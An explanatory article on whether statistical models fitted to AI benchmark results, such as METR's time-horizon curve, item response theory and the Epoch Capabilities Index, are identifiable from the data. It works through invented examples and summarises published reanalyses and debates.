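# Identifiability of explanatory models fitted to AI evaluation results

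## What a fitted model of test results claims, and when the data leave it undecided

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the data, under stated assumptions, determine a single value for it. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, trace the identification problem to economists writing between 1915 and 1928. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, developed a general theory for models with a finite number of unknowns.

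The same problem arises in AI evaluation. Researchers give an AI system a set of tasks, record which ones it passes, and fit a simple formula to the results. They then use the formula to explain the results, for example by saying that the system fails at a constant rate per minute of work, or that one general ability drives its scores on every test. With results from many systems over several years, they may conclude that capability grows exponentially. Often several formulas fit the same results about equally well but have different implications for what nobody measured, so a good fit alone cannot show that the results support only one explanation.

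The formula is a statistical model, but AI researchers also call the thing under test a "model", which makes sentences about both hard to follow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses "model" only for the formula. That usage is worth adopting, with "AI system" for the thing under test.

### Passes, failures and human times

An evaluation of this kind produces a table. In the table Nguyen and Fithian analyse, each row records one run, meaning one attempt by one AI system at one task. The row lists the system, the task, the run number, the outcome (pass or fail) and the task's human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for it. Repeated runs matter because a system can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

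The table comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its method with 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Sixty-six are very short, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run about thirty times faster, and no task exceeds 30 hours. Some tasks yield a graded score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance.

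The 228 tasks fall into 79 task families, each containing between one and twenty similar tasks. A system that passes one task in a family will probably pass the others, so twenty tasks from one family provide less information than twenty unrelated tasks.

METR estimates a task's human time by paying professionals to attempt it, typically collecting about four attempts per task, and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. (The geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours is one hour.) For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate. Timings are especially scarce for long tasks, which matter most for recent systems. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human times are therefore partly guesses, which is a source of error separate from the choice of formula.

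Each AI system attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight attempts per task, while METR's current method page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Even six attempts per task produce 1,368 pass-or-fail results for one system.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's Time Horizon 1.1 in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The earlier data are still better for studying identifiability, because both METR staff and outside statisticians have refitted them with different formulas.

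### The standard curve

METR summarises each system with a success curve, which gives the probability of success p as a function of human time t. The standard version is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

It has two parameters, h and b, and METR estimates a separate pair for each system. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the system passes half its runs. It measures task difficulty by how long humans take, not by how long the system works.

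The slope b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Under the formula, the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) equal (t/h)^b, so doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure if b = 1 and quadruples them if b = 2.

Once h and b have values, every other horizon follows. Rearranging the formula for the human time at which success equals p gives

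t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For p = 80% the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The same formula gives a 99% or 99.9% horizon even if no task in the suite is short enough to check it. METR does not report the 99% horizon. It explains that measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and that the answer would depend heavily on choices of method.

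### Sixty invented runs

The calculations use a small invented data set. An AI system makes 20 independent runs at each of three task lengths, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It passes 16 runs at 15 minutes, 10 at 1 hour and 4 at 4 hours.

| Human time | Runs | Successes | Observed rate | Standard curve, h = 60 minutes, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 16 | 80% | 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80% |
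| 1 hour | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 4 | 20% | 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% |

The standard curve with h = 60 minutes and b = 1 passes through all three rates exactly. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 60/99 of a minute, about 36 seconds. There are runs to compare with the 80% horizon but none to compare with the 99% horizon.

Researchers usually estimate such values by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a pair of parameter values is the probability that the model, with those values filled in, assigns to the results that actually occurred. For independent runs, it is the product of the predicted chance of success for each pass and the predicted chance of failure for each fail. In the example, the product is 0.8^32 × 0.5^20 × 0.2^8, or roughly 2 × 10^-15. Any particular sequence of 60 passes and failures is improbable, so this number is useful mainly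 for comparison with the likelihoods of other parameter values. If h moves to two hours and b stays at 1, the likelihood drops to a fifteenth of that value. If h stays at one hour and b halves, it drops to a little under a fifth. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the pair with the highest likelihood. Computers do this with the logarithm of the likelihood because sums are easier to handle than products.

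METR's fit departs from this recipe only in dividing each task's contribution by the square root of the size of the task's family, so that a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Until March 2026, the fit also penalized steep slopes. A METR note by Alexander Barry describes this penalty as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, although the test results had not changed.

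The product rule also assumes that runs are independent, given how long the task takes a human, and in METR's data they are not. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one system on one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. They call the independence assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the success curves derived from it need not be wrong. A curve can have the right average success rate at each task length even if the model is wrong about how results are distributed around that average.

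### Describing results and explaining them

A table of success rates by task length is a description. So is a smooth curve through the rates, as long as people use it only for the kinds of task and the range of lengths in the test. An explanation also accounts for why the rates come out as they do, and that account yields predictions for untested cases.

The standard curve can be read as a description or as an explanation. As a description, h = 60 minutes means that the system passes about half its runs on tasks in this suite that take people about an hour. As an explanation, it means that tasks get harder for AI systems by the same amount with every doubling of human time, from seconds to days, and that h is the system's position on this scale. The results could confirm the description and still contradict the explanation. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise at different rates over different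 ranges of human time, and find that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

Biologists who fit equations to data from experiments on cells make a similar distinction. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) call a model good if it describes the data reasonably well and makes predictions that an experiment could refute, and useful only if it also gives insight into the biological system. By these definitions, many models fitted to AI results are good but not yet useful.

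*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits the safety benchmark HarmBench by applying item response theory to the results of 81 AI systems on 398 test items. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions. One of the audit's checks is whether several hidden abilities predict responses left out of the fitting better than a single ability does. Even if they do, the extra dimensions "do not by themselves name the constructs", according to the paper. Better prediction could show that the benchmark measures more than one thing without showing whether the second thing is caution, obedience or a habit of giving short answers.

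*Position* (2025) considers how much an explanation brings in from outside the data, and argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. It sets out four theories, derives a way of estimating ability from each, and tests seven open-source language models on eight tasks. The theories make different assumptions, and their results are not comparable with one another. On this view, an ability score has no settled meaning until someone states the theory behind it. That seems right for scores meant to explain, but a plain success rate on a stated set of tasks does not need such a theory.

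### What unlimited data would fix, and what the data at hand fix

A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited data from the same kind of test would fix its value. Suppose the evaluator in the example had used only 15-minute tasks. With unlimited runs, the evaluator would learn that the success rate at that length is 80%. But h = 60 with b = 1 gives that rate, and so does h = 30 with b = 2, because 15/60 and (15/30)^2 both equal a quarter. So tasks of a single length make the success rate at that length structurally identifiable, but not h or b.

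Dufour and Hsiao give an even simpler example. If the average of some measurement equals one unknown number minus another, the data can determine the difference but never the two numbers. The same is true in item response theory, where success depends on ability minus difficulty, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Kwa and colleagues avoid the problem by using human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the results, so their horizons are in minutes and hours rather than on an arbitrary scale. This approach assumes that human time tracks difficulty for AI systems.

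The data leave more undecided when a model has several hidden abilities. *SkillEval* (2026) repeatedly fits IRTNet, a neural version of item response theory that gives each AI system a list of ability numbers, and finds that the lists from different fits have a correlation of about zero. Part of the reason is that such a model's axes can be rotated without changing its predictions, but even the best possible realignment raises the average correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so rotation can't fully explain the disagreement. The paper's own method ties each number to a named skill in advance and reaches a correlation of 0.96. This stability comes from naming the skills in advance, and another set of names might be just as stable.

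A quantity is practically identifiable if the data an evaluator actually has fix it to a usefully narrow range. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is not practically identifiable on Time Horizon 1.1. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The system solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to put a firm upper limit on h. More tasks of sufficient length would provide that limit, so the formula is not at fault and the wide interval comes from a shortage of data.

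Wieland and colleagues use a weaker criterion, under which a parameter is practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite. An interval of 5 to 66 hours therefore passes. This criterion distinguishes parameters that the data bound on both sides from those they leave unbounded, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide whether a system can do a day's work or a week's.

### Two values of one parameter, or two models

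The third notion, observational equivalence, applies to two models when every possible data set of the given kind has the same probability under both. Suppose a system passes half of a supply of two-hour tasks. It may have an even chance of passing each task, or it may be certain to pass half of them and certain to fail the rest. An evaluator who draws tasks at random and runs each one once cannot tell these two accounts apart, however many tasks she draws.

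Running each task a second time would distinguish the two accounts. The two runs would agree on about half the tasks if the system had an even chance on each, and on all of them if each task's outcome were fixed. Whether two models are equivalent therefore depends on the kind of data as well as on the models, and changing the test design can make them distinguishable. METR's repeated runs show that GPT-5 fell between the two accounts. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, six independent runs would all agree on only about one task in 32.

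The earlier ambiguity, between h = 60 with b = 1 and h = 30 with b = 2, was of a different sort. Those are two settings of one model, and a second task length settles the matter. In logarithms the standard curve reads

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

A success rate of 50% at one hour makes the left side zero, so h must be 60 minutes. A rate of 80% at 15 minutes makes the left side ln 4, and ln 60 − ln 15 is also ln 4, so b must be 1. In principle, runs at two lengths are enough to identify both parameters structurally, and the example has runs at three.

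All of this takes the logistic formula for granted. A different formula also passes through the three rates exactly, a straight line on which success drops by 15 percentage points with every doubling of human time:

p = 0.5 − 0.15 × log2(t/60)

Kwa and colleagues draw a line of the same form through success rates averaged over all their AI systems, and it accounts for 83% of the variation. As an explanation, the line has an obvious weakness, because it must stop at 100% just below six minutes and at zero near ten hours. But with these numbers, the line and the curve give the same probability to every possible set of results at 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, so even a million more runs at those lengths would not distinguish them. At eight hours, however, the curve gives a success rate of 11% and the line 5%. The 99% horizon is 36 seconds on the curve and a little over six minutes on the line,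 a tenfold difference in a figure that someone might want for a safety case.

Writing about economics, Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) argue in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* that a model whose parameters are all identified can still be observationally equivalent to another model, and that researchers can still misinterpret it. Showing that the data single out h and b within the standard curve therefore doesn't show that they single out the standard curve itself.

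In the running example, both parameters are identifiable within the curve, and the curve matches each observed rate exactly. No formula that assigns one success rate to each length can give those 60 results a higher probability. However, fitting the results this well does not establish that the curve is true.

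## Deciding which quantity the fit has to deliver

In the running example, the standard curve and the straight line give the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of ten. Identifiability is therefore a property of a target quantity, meaning the number or claim the fit is meant to deliver, and the same fit can determine some targets but not others.

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines a chosen quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in all the states of the world that would produce the same observations. If its value differs between those states, the observations may still narrow it to a set of values, called the identification region.

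Suppose unlimited runs had shown success rates of 90% at 15 minutes and 50% at one hour. An evaluator who assumes only that success falls continuously with task length can place the 80% horizon somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour. Adding the logistic formula alone narrows that range to a single value, about 25 minutes.

### Five uses, in order of demand

Summarising results is the least demanding use of the data. To report that the invented system passed 30 of its 60 runs, an evaluator needs a list of tasks and a scoring rule, but no formula. The evaluator still has to choose a target, however, by deciding how much each task counts. Nguyen and Fithian score their fits with three sets of weights. Equal weight per task describes performance on a task drawn at random from the suite, equal weight per family describes performance on a randomly drawn family, and METR's square-root weighting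 lies in between.

Estimating a value inside the measured range requires results on both sides of it and an assumption that success changes smoothly in between. At 30 minutes, where the example has no runs, the curve gives 67% and the line 65%, a difference few people would care about. Real 80% horizons often lie inside the measured range too, but METR's formula does not estimate them from nearby tasks alone. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so the fit can't adjust its top and bottom separately. As a result, a system that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

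A value in the tail, such as the 99% horizon, needs far more data. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite. That agrees with a simple calculation. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks, so a perfect record on many fewer tasks would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow suite may omit the kind that the system would fail in use. Scoring errors must also be much rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them.

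Forecasting requires results from many systems over time and an assumption about the shape of growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to the same results about equally well and gets very different dates from them. Kwa gives a similar warning about a forecasting model from the AI Futures group. A single parameter for how sharply growth accelerates can move that model's predicted date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on that parameter.

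Some forecasts also predict a quantity that nobody has defined. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project with no feedback. None of METR's tasks involves repeated interaction with a human, so Kwa says there is no right answer about which meaning applies.

A trend can be known more accurately than the values it is fitted to. If every human time in METR's table were 25% too long, every horizon would also be 25% too long, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa similarly argues that the slope of the trend hardly depends on whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. This argument is weaker if the errors depend on task length. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with observing that a systematic error in the longer tasks, which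 are mostly untimed, could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Identifying a mechanism is the most demanding use of a fit, because it requires data on which rival mechanisms predict different results. Suppose someone takes METR's curve to show that length makes tasks hard for AI systems. Kwa mentions two findings that this account would have to explain, and adding more software tasks of the usual kind would not explain either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate, although price should roughly track engineers' hours. Kwa doesn't know why. And when METR applied its method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the systems perceive screens poorly.

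### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

"80% horizon" can refer to two different quantities, because tasks that take people the same time can differ in how hard they are for an AI system. Moss calls these the typical and marginal horizons. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which the system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the task length at which its average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

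A small calculation shows how the quantities differ. Suppose that at every task length, a third of the tasks are easy, a third are average and a third are hard. The odds of success are four times as high on an easy task as on an average one, and a quarter as high on a hard task.

| Tasks of one length | Where an average task has a 50% chance | Where an average task has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
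| Hard third | 20% | 50% |
| Average third | 50% | 80% |
| Easy third | 80% | 94% |
| Mean over all three | 50% | 75% |

At 50%, the hard tasks lose 30 percentage points and the easy ones gain 30, so the mean does not change. At 80%, the hard tasks still lose 30 points, but the easy ones can gain only 14 because they are already close to 100%. The mean falls to 75%, and the system reaches a mean of 80% only on shorter tasks. The typical and marginal horizons are therefore the same at 50%, but the marginal horizon is shorter at 80%.

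The success rates determine the marginal 80% horizon but not the typical one. In the running example, the 80% success rate at 15 minutes is an average over the evaluator's tasks, so the marginal 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the typical horizon is also 15 minutes. With the mixture in the table, a steeper curve for the average task (b = 1.26 instead of 1) reproduces all three observed rates, but the typical horizon becomes 20 minutes. To determine how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, an evaluator would need additional data, such as repeated runs on the same tasks or results from several AI systems.

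Medical statisticians have the same problem when they predict outcomes for patients at a hospital that was not in their data. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation for differences that follow a normal distribution. To get from the typical case to the average, divide the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by

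√(1 + 0.35 σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the log-odds between hospitals, or here between tasks. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, which no division can change. For a normal spread with the same variance as in the table, the formula turns 80% into 76%.

### Moss's reanalysis and the replies from METR

Moss refitted METR's results with a Bayesian form of item response theory, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the unknowns. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which varies around a value that depends on how long the task takes humans. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. Moss took METR's reported figure of 15 minutes to be roughly a typical horizon. He argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR was therefore overstating 80% horizons by about a factor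 of ten.

Unequal difficulty alone can't explain the 26-fold gap between 21 minutes and 0.8. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If difficulties are normally distributed, 80% of tasks are no more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A system that passed every task below a sharp difficulty limit and failed every task above it would therefore have a marginal 80% horizon only about 3.7 (4.7^0.84) times shorter than its typical one. If success fell gradually with difficulty, the gap would be smaller still. The rest of the gap may come from the slopes, since Moss's model also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. On a task with a very shallow slope, success stays near 50% even when the task is short, which lowers the average success rate.

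Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal quantity. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, and never estimates an average difficulty. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed, arguing that a model with separate task difficulties has to average over them afterwards, whereas the shape of METR's curve already reflects the variation. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes a typical horizon, but doubted that METR's horizon could be marginal without explicit averaging.

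The medical simulations support Kwa and Barry on this point. Pavlou and colleagues used a score that is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With the strongest clustering they tried, a plain logistic regression that ignored the clusters scored 0.96 and explicit averaging scored 0.98. Setting every cluster's effect to zero, which corresponds to the typical case, scored 0.79. A plain fit can therefore estimate averages well, as long as the average success rate roughly follows a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the time horizon is also marginal, since their success curve is the expected success over tasks of a given length.

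If METR and Moss are both estimating a marginal horizon, however, 15 minutes and 0.8 minutes can't both be close to the truth. Kwa pointed to a similar disagreement over what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5, while METR estimated 42. Barry also tried to estimate the marginal horizon, using his own Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons for the best recent systems were about twice METR's. He said that his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, and that most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

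Barry suggests that the human times are the cause. Some are experts' guesses rather than timings, and when a guess is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss's model treats every recorded time as exact, so it counts these errors as real variation in difficulty, which shortens the marginal 80% horizon. Barry handled timed and estimated tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons.

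In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. He also finds that these errors shorten METR's own 80% horizons. Correcting for them might lengthen the horizons by about 20%, though he can't rule out anything from no change to 50%. The correction would move METR's figures further from Moss's. Moss had already written that treating human times as uncertain should narrow the gap between typical and marginal, by an unknown amount.

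This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Barry offered it as a guess after a quick look at Moss's code, and in March he wrote that he had not yet explored Bayesian models, or models with separate task difficulties, thoroughly enough to present them. The explanation also suggests that "marginal" needs a further qualification. Barry's horizon is an average over tasks whose length someone has measured. A manager who can only roughly guess how long a job would take a person faces both errors in her guess and variation in difficulty. An average over guessed lengths may be the better target for her, even though it gives a shorter 80% horizon.

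### What Kwa says a horizon means

Kwa wrote his January note because he thought people were overstating the precision of the horizons and drawing conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. A horizon is measured in the time a person would need for a task, so it does not show how long an AI system can work by itself. When a system succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the person would.

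Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect, so people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than two hours to a system with a two-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles, the system may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix, so the share of work it can take over does not double. To estimate how much a system speeds up research, Kwa would want records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking output, which pass rates don't include.

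The human times also depend on conventions. Top engineers would be faster than METR's skilled professionals, which would shorten the horizons. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average times by about 25%. METR also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project would need less time.

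Kwa uses Claude Opus 4.5 to show how imprecise the estimates are. METR's estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because the systems' results are correlated, but he still sees little sense in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

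He stands by the result he considers most important, a long-run trend in which horizons double every six to seven months. Extended in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the trend reaches a month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030.

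## Checking what even unlimited data could not determine

An evaluator can check structural identifiability before she has any results, because the check uses only the model's formula. She writes out the likelihood and looks for changes to the parameters that leave it the same for every possible set of results. If such a change alters the quantity she wants to estimate, even unlimited data of that kind can't determine that quantity. She can then adopt a convention that picks one of the equivalent sets of parameter values, such as setting one task's difficulty to zero, or report only quantities that are the same in all of them.

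If runs are independent and scored pass or fail, the likelihood depends on the parameters only through each run's predicted chance of success, so we only need to look for parameter changes that don't affect those chances. The standard curve has no such changes once there are runs at two different task lengths. Item response theory has several because it has to estimate difficulty from the results.

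### Shifting and stretching the scale

The one-parameter model gives each AI system an ability θ and each task a difficulty d. The log-odds of success are the difference between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task, which sets how sharply success on that task rises with ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − d)

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, write out both models for AI systems. They point out that even the two-parameter model orders systems the same way on every task, with more able systems having a better chance of success.

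The table applies the two-parameter model to two invented AI systems and two tasks.

| | Original values | Add 1 to every ability and difficulty | Double the original abilities and difficulties, halve the discriminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of system A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ability of system B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 1: difficulty, discrimination | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Task 2: difficulty, discrimination | 1.5, 2 | 2.5, 2 | 3, 1 |
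| A's chance on task 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A's chance on task 2 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| B's chance on task 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B's chance on task 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For system A on task 2, the log-odds are 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1 with the original values, 2 × (2 − 2.5) = −1 after the shift, and 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 after the stretch. In the one-parameter model, the shift still leaves the log-odds unchanged, but the stretch does not, because there is no discrimination parameter to offset it. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds also stay the same if abilities and difficulties are multiplied by a negative number and discriminations are divided by it. This reverses the scale, so the best system has the lowest "ability" and every discrimination is negative.

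System A's ability is therefore not identifiable, and neither is its lead over B, which is 1 in two of the columns and 2 in the other. However, A's log-odds advantage over B is the same in every column, at 1 on task 1 and 2 on task 2. With a third system C, the ratio of the ability gap between A and B to the gap between B and C would also be the same in every column. An evaluator can report these quantities without choosing a scale.

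### Conventions that fix the scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The formula predicts an AI system's score on a benchmark from the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, removes the two freedoms by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-5's capability is 2.65.

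The current index uses a different convention. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmark difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. A final conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's two scores, 2.65 and 150, don't conflict because they are on different scales, like 20°C and 68°F.

The convention used to set the scale affects which scores show uncertainty. Because the conversion fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, neither has an error bar, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to those two. GPT-5's score is exactly 150 because the conversion sets it there, not because its capability is known exactly.

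Fitting software can also hide the problem by returning a single answer for a quantity that the results do not determine at all. Ho and colleagues, for example, add a penalty on large parameter values. Such a penalty generally favours one version over the shifted and stretched ones, because their parameter values differ in size. A prior distribution in a Bayesian fit can do the same.

Nguyen and Fithian need a convention for a different reason. To let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, they use models of the form

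ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − b × f(t)

where c differs between AI systems, all systems share the slope b, and f is a flexible rising curve that converts human time into difficulty. Replacing f with 2f + 3, halving b and adding 1.5b to c changes no prediction. To exclude such changes, they require f to equal the base-2 logarithm of human time for the shortest task in the data and again for the longest. Between those endpoints the curve is free to bend.

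The 50% horizon, the human time at which f(t) equals c/b, doesn't depend on this convention. The change turns f into 2f + 3 and c/b into 2c/b + 3, so the two are still equal at the same human time. A flat stretch of f also stays flat. The horizon and the position of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes are therefore findings, but a task's difficulty of 7 has meaning only under the convention.

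### Several abilities

When an explanatory model has two abilities, the choice of axes is arbitrary. Suppose coding questions depend only on a coding ability and maths questions only on a maths ability, and an AI system has log-odds of 3 on a typical coding question and 1 on a typical maths question. Someone else could describe the same system by its general level, the sum of the two numbers (4), and its lean towards coding, the difference between them (2). Half the level plus half the lean gives the 3 for coding, and half the level minus half the lean gives the 1 for maths.

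Any system can be described either by a coding ability and a maths ability or by a general level and a lean toward one of the two subjects, so no amount of results could show which pair AI systems actually have. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, because converting one description into the other rotates the axes.

Luo and colleagues deal with this by reporting only what rotation does not change. They place 1,348 language systems and 5,761 questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on a two-dimensional map, where a system is more likely to answer a question correctly if the two are close together. Turning or reflecting the map preserves all distances, so they leave out the axes and interpret only relative positions. Even then, naming a cluster requires outside evidence. The benchmark's navigation questions form two groups, and when the researchers looked up the questions, they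 found that one group contained the 145 whose correct answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Without that check, someone might have taken the groups for two kinds of spatial reasoning.

The other solution is to add assumptions until only one set of axes remains. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four abilities to the scores of AI systems and of nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark have a score. The model assumes that more of an ability never lowers a score, which rules out descriptions such as the lean towards coding. Even so, repeated runs of the fitting program converged on two different sets of axes.

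The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and made the fit favour improvement from one release in a family of AI systems to the next. All ten runs now produced the same axes, but four still placed the human groups and 18 of the AI systems differently from the other six, while describing the scores equally well. The best AI systems have probably passed average humans at abstract puzzles according to those six runs, but are still below them according to the four.

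Missing scores cause part of the problem, and filling them in might settle where the human groups belong. But the runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added both assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that AI systems have these four abilities.

### A proof of identifiability, and its assumptions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, avoid rotation by tying each hidden trait to its own kind of data. Their model is for AI systems that write out their reasoning before answering. Ability θ affects only whether the answer is correct, and "speed" τ affects only the length of the reasoning:

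chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + e)

ln(length) = w − vτ + random variation

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which looks much like the logistic curve. Each question has an easiness e, a typical log length w, and two discriminations, a and v. Across AI systems, θ and τ follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and an unknown correlation. By convention, these means and variances set the origin and unit of both scales.

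The theorem applies when at least three questions have a non-zero a, at least three have a non-zero v, and the values of a and the values of v each have a positive sum. Under these conditions, no other setting of the question parameters and the correlation gives the same probabilities for all possible sets of results.

Two questions are not enough to determine how closely each one follows ability. In this kind of model, the correlation between two questions (strictly, between the continuous variables behind the right and wrong answers) is the product of two numbers, one for each question, that measure how closely the question follows ability. A correlation of 0.36 could be 0.6 × 0.6 or 0.9 × 0.4. A third question supplies two more correlations, and if all three correlations are 0.36, the questions' numbers must be either all 0.6 or all −0.6. The negative solution is the upside-down scale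 again, and requiring the numbers to have a positive sum excludes it.

The proof covers the questions and the correlation between the traits, but it doesn't show that a finite test determines any one system's ability. A separate theorem describes how the uncertainty about an individual system behaves as the number of questions grows. The proof also takes the normal curve and the normal distribution of traits as given, and assumes that test takers' traits are independent of one another. That last assumption looks doubtful in the paper's own data, because the same system can appear as two test takers. Xu and colleagues got 138 test takers by prompting over 80 open-source AI systems in two ways on four sets of maths problems.

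### Bending the ability axis

Shifting, stretching and rotating all turn a straight line into another straight line. If the shape of the success curve is also open to choice, the ability axis can be bent as well. Write S for e^θ and D for e^d. The one-parameter model then becomes

p = S / (S + D)

which gives exactly the same predictions. Suppose an AI developer's systems have values of θ of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. On that axis they improve by equal steps. Their values of S are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which is exponential growth. Test results can't show which of the two is the true ability.

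Any other increasing function of ability would fit the scores equally well, provided the success curve changes to match. The ECI excludes most of these alternatives by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, unlimited scores would determine only the order of the AI systems, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

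In the one-parameter model, one advantage of θ over other axes is that each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on the index. When an AI system's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The odds of success roughly double on WeirdML and rise about eightfold on ARC-AGI.

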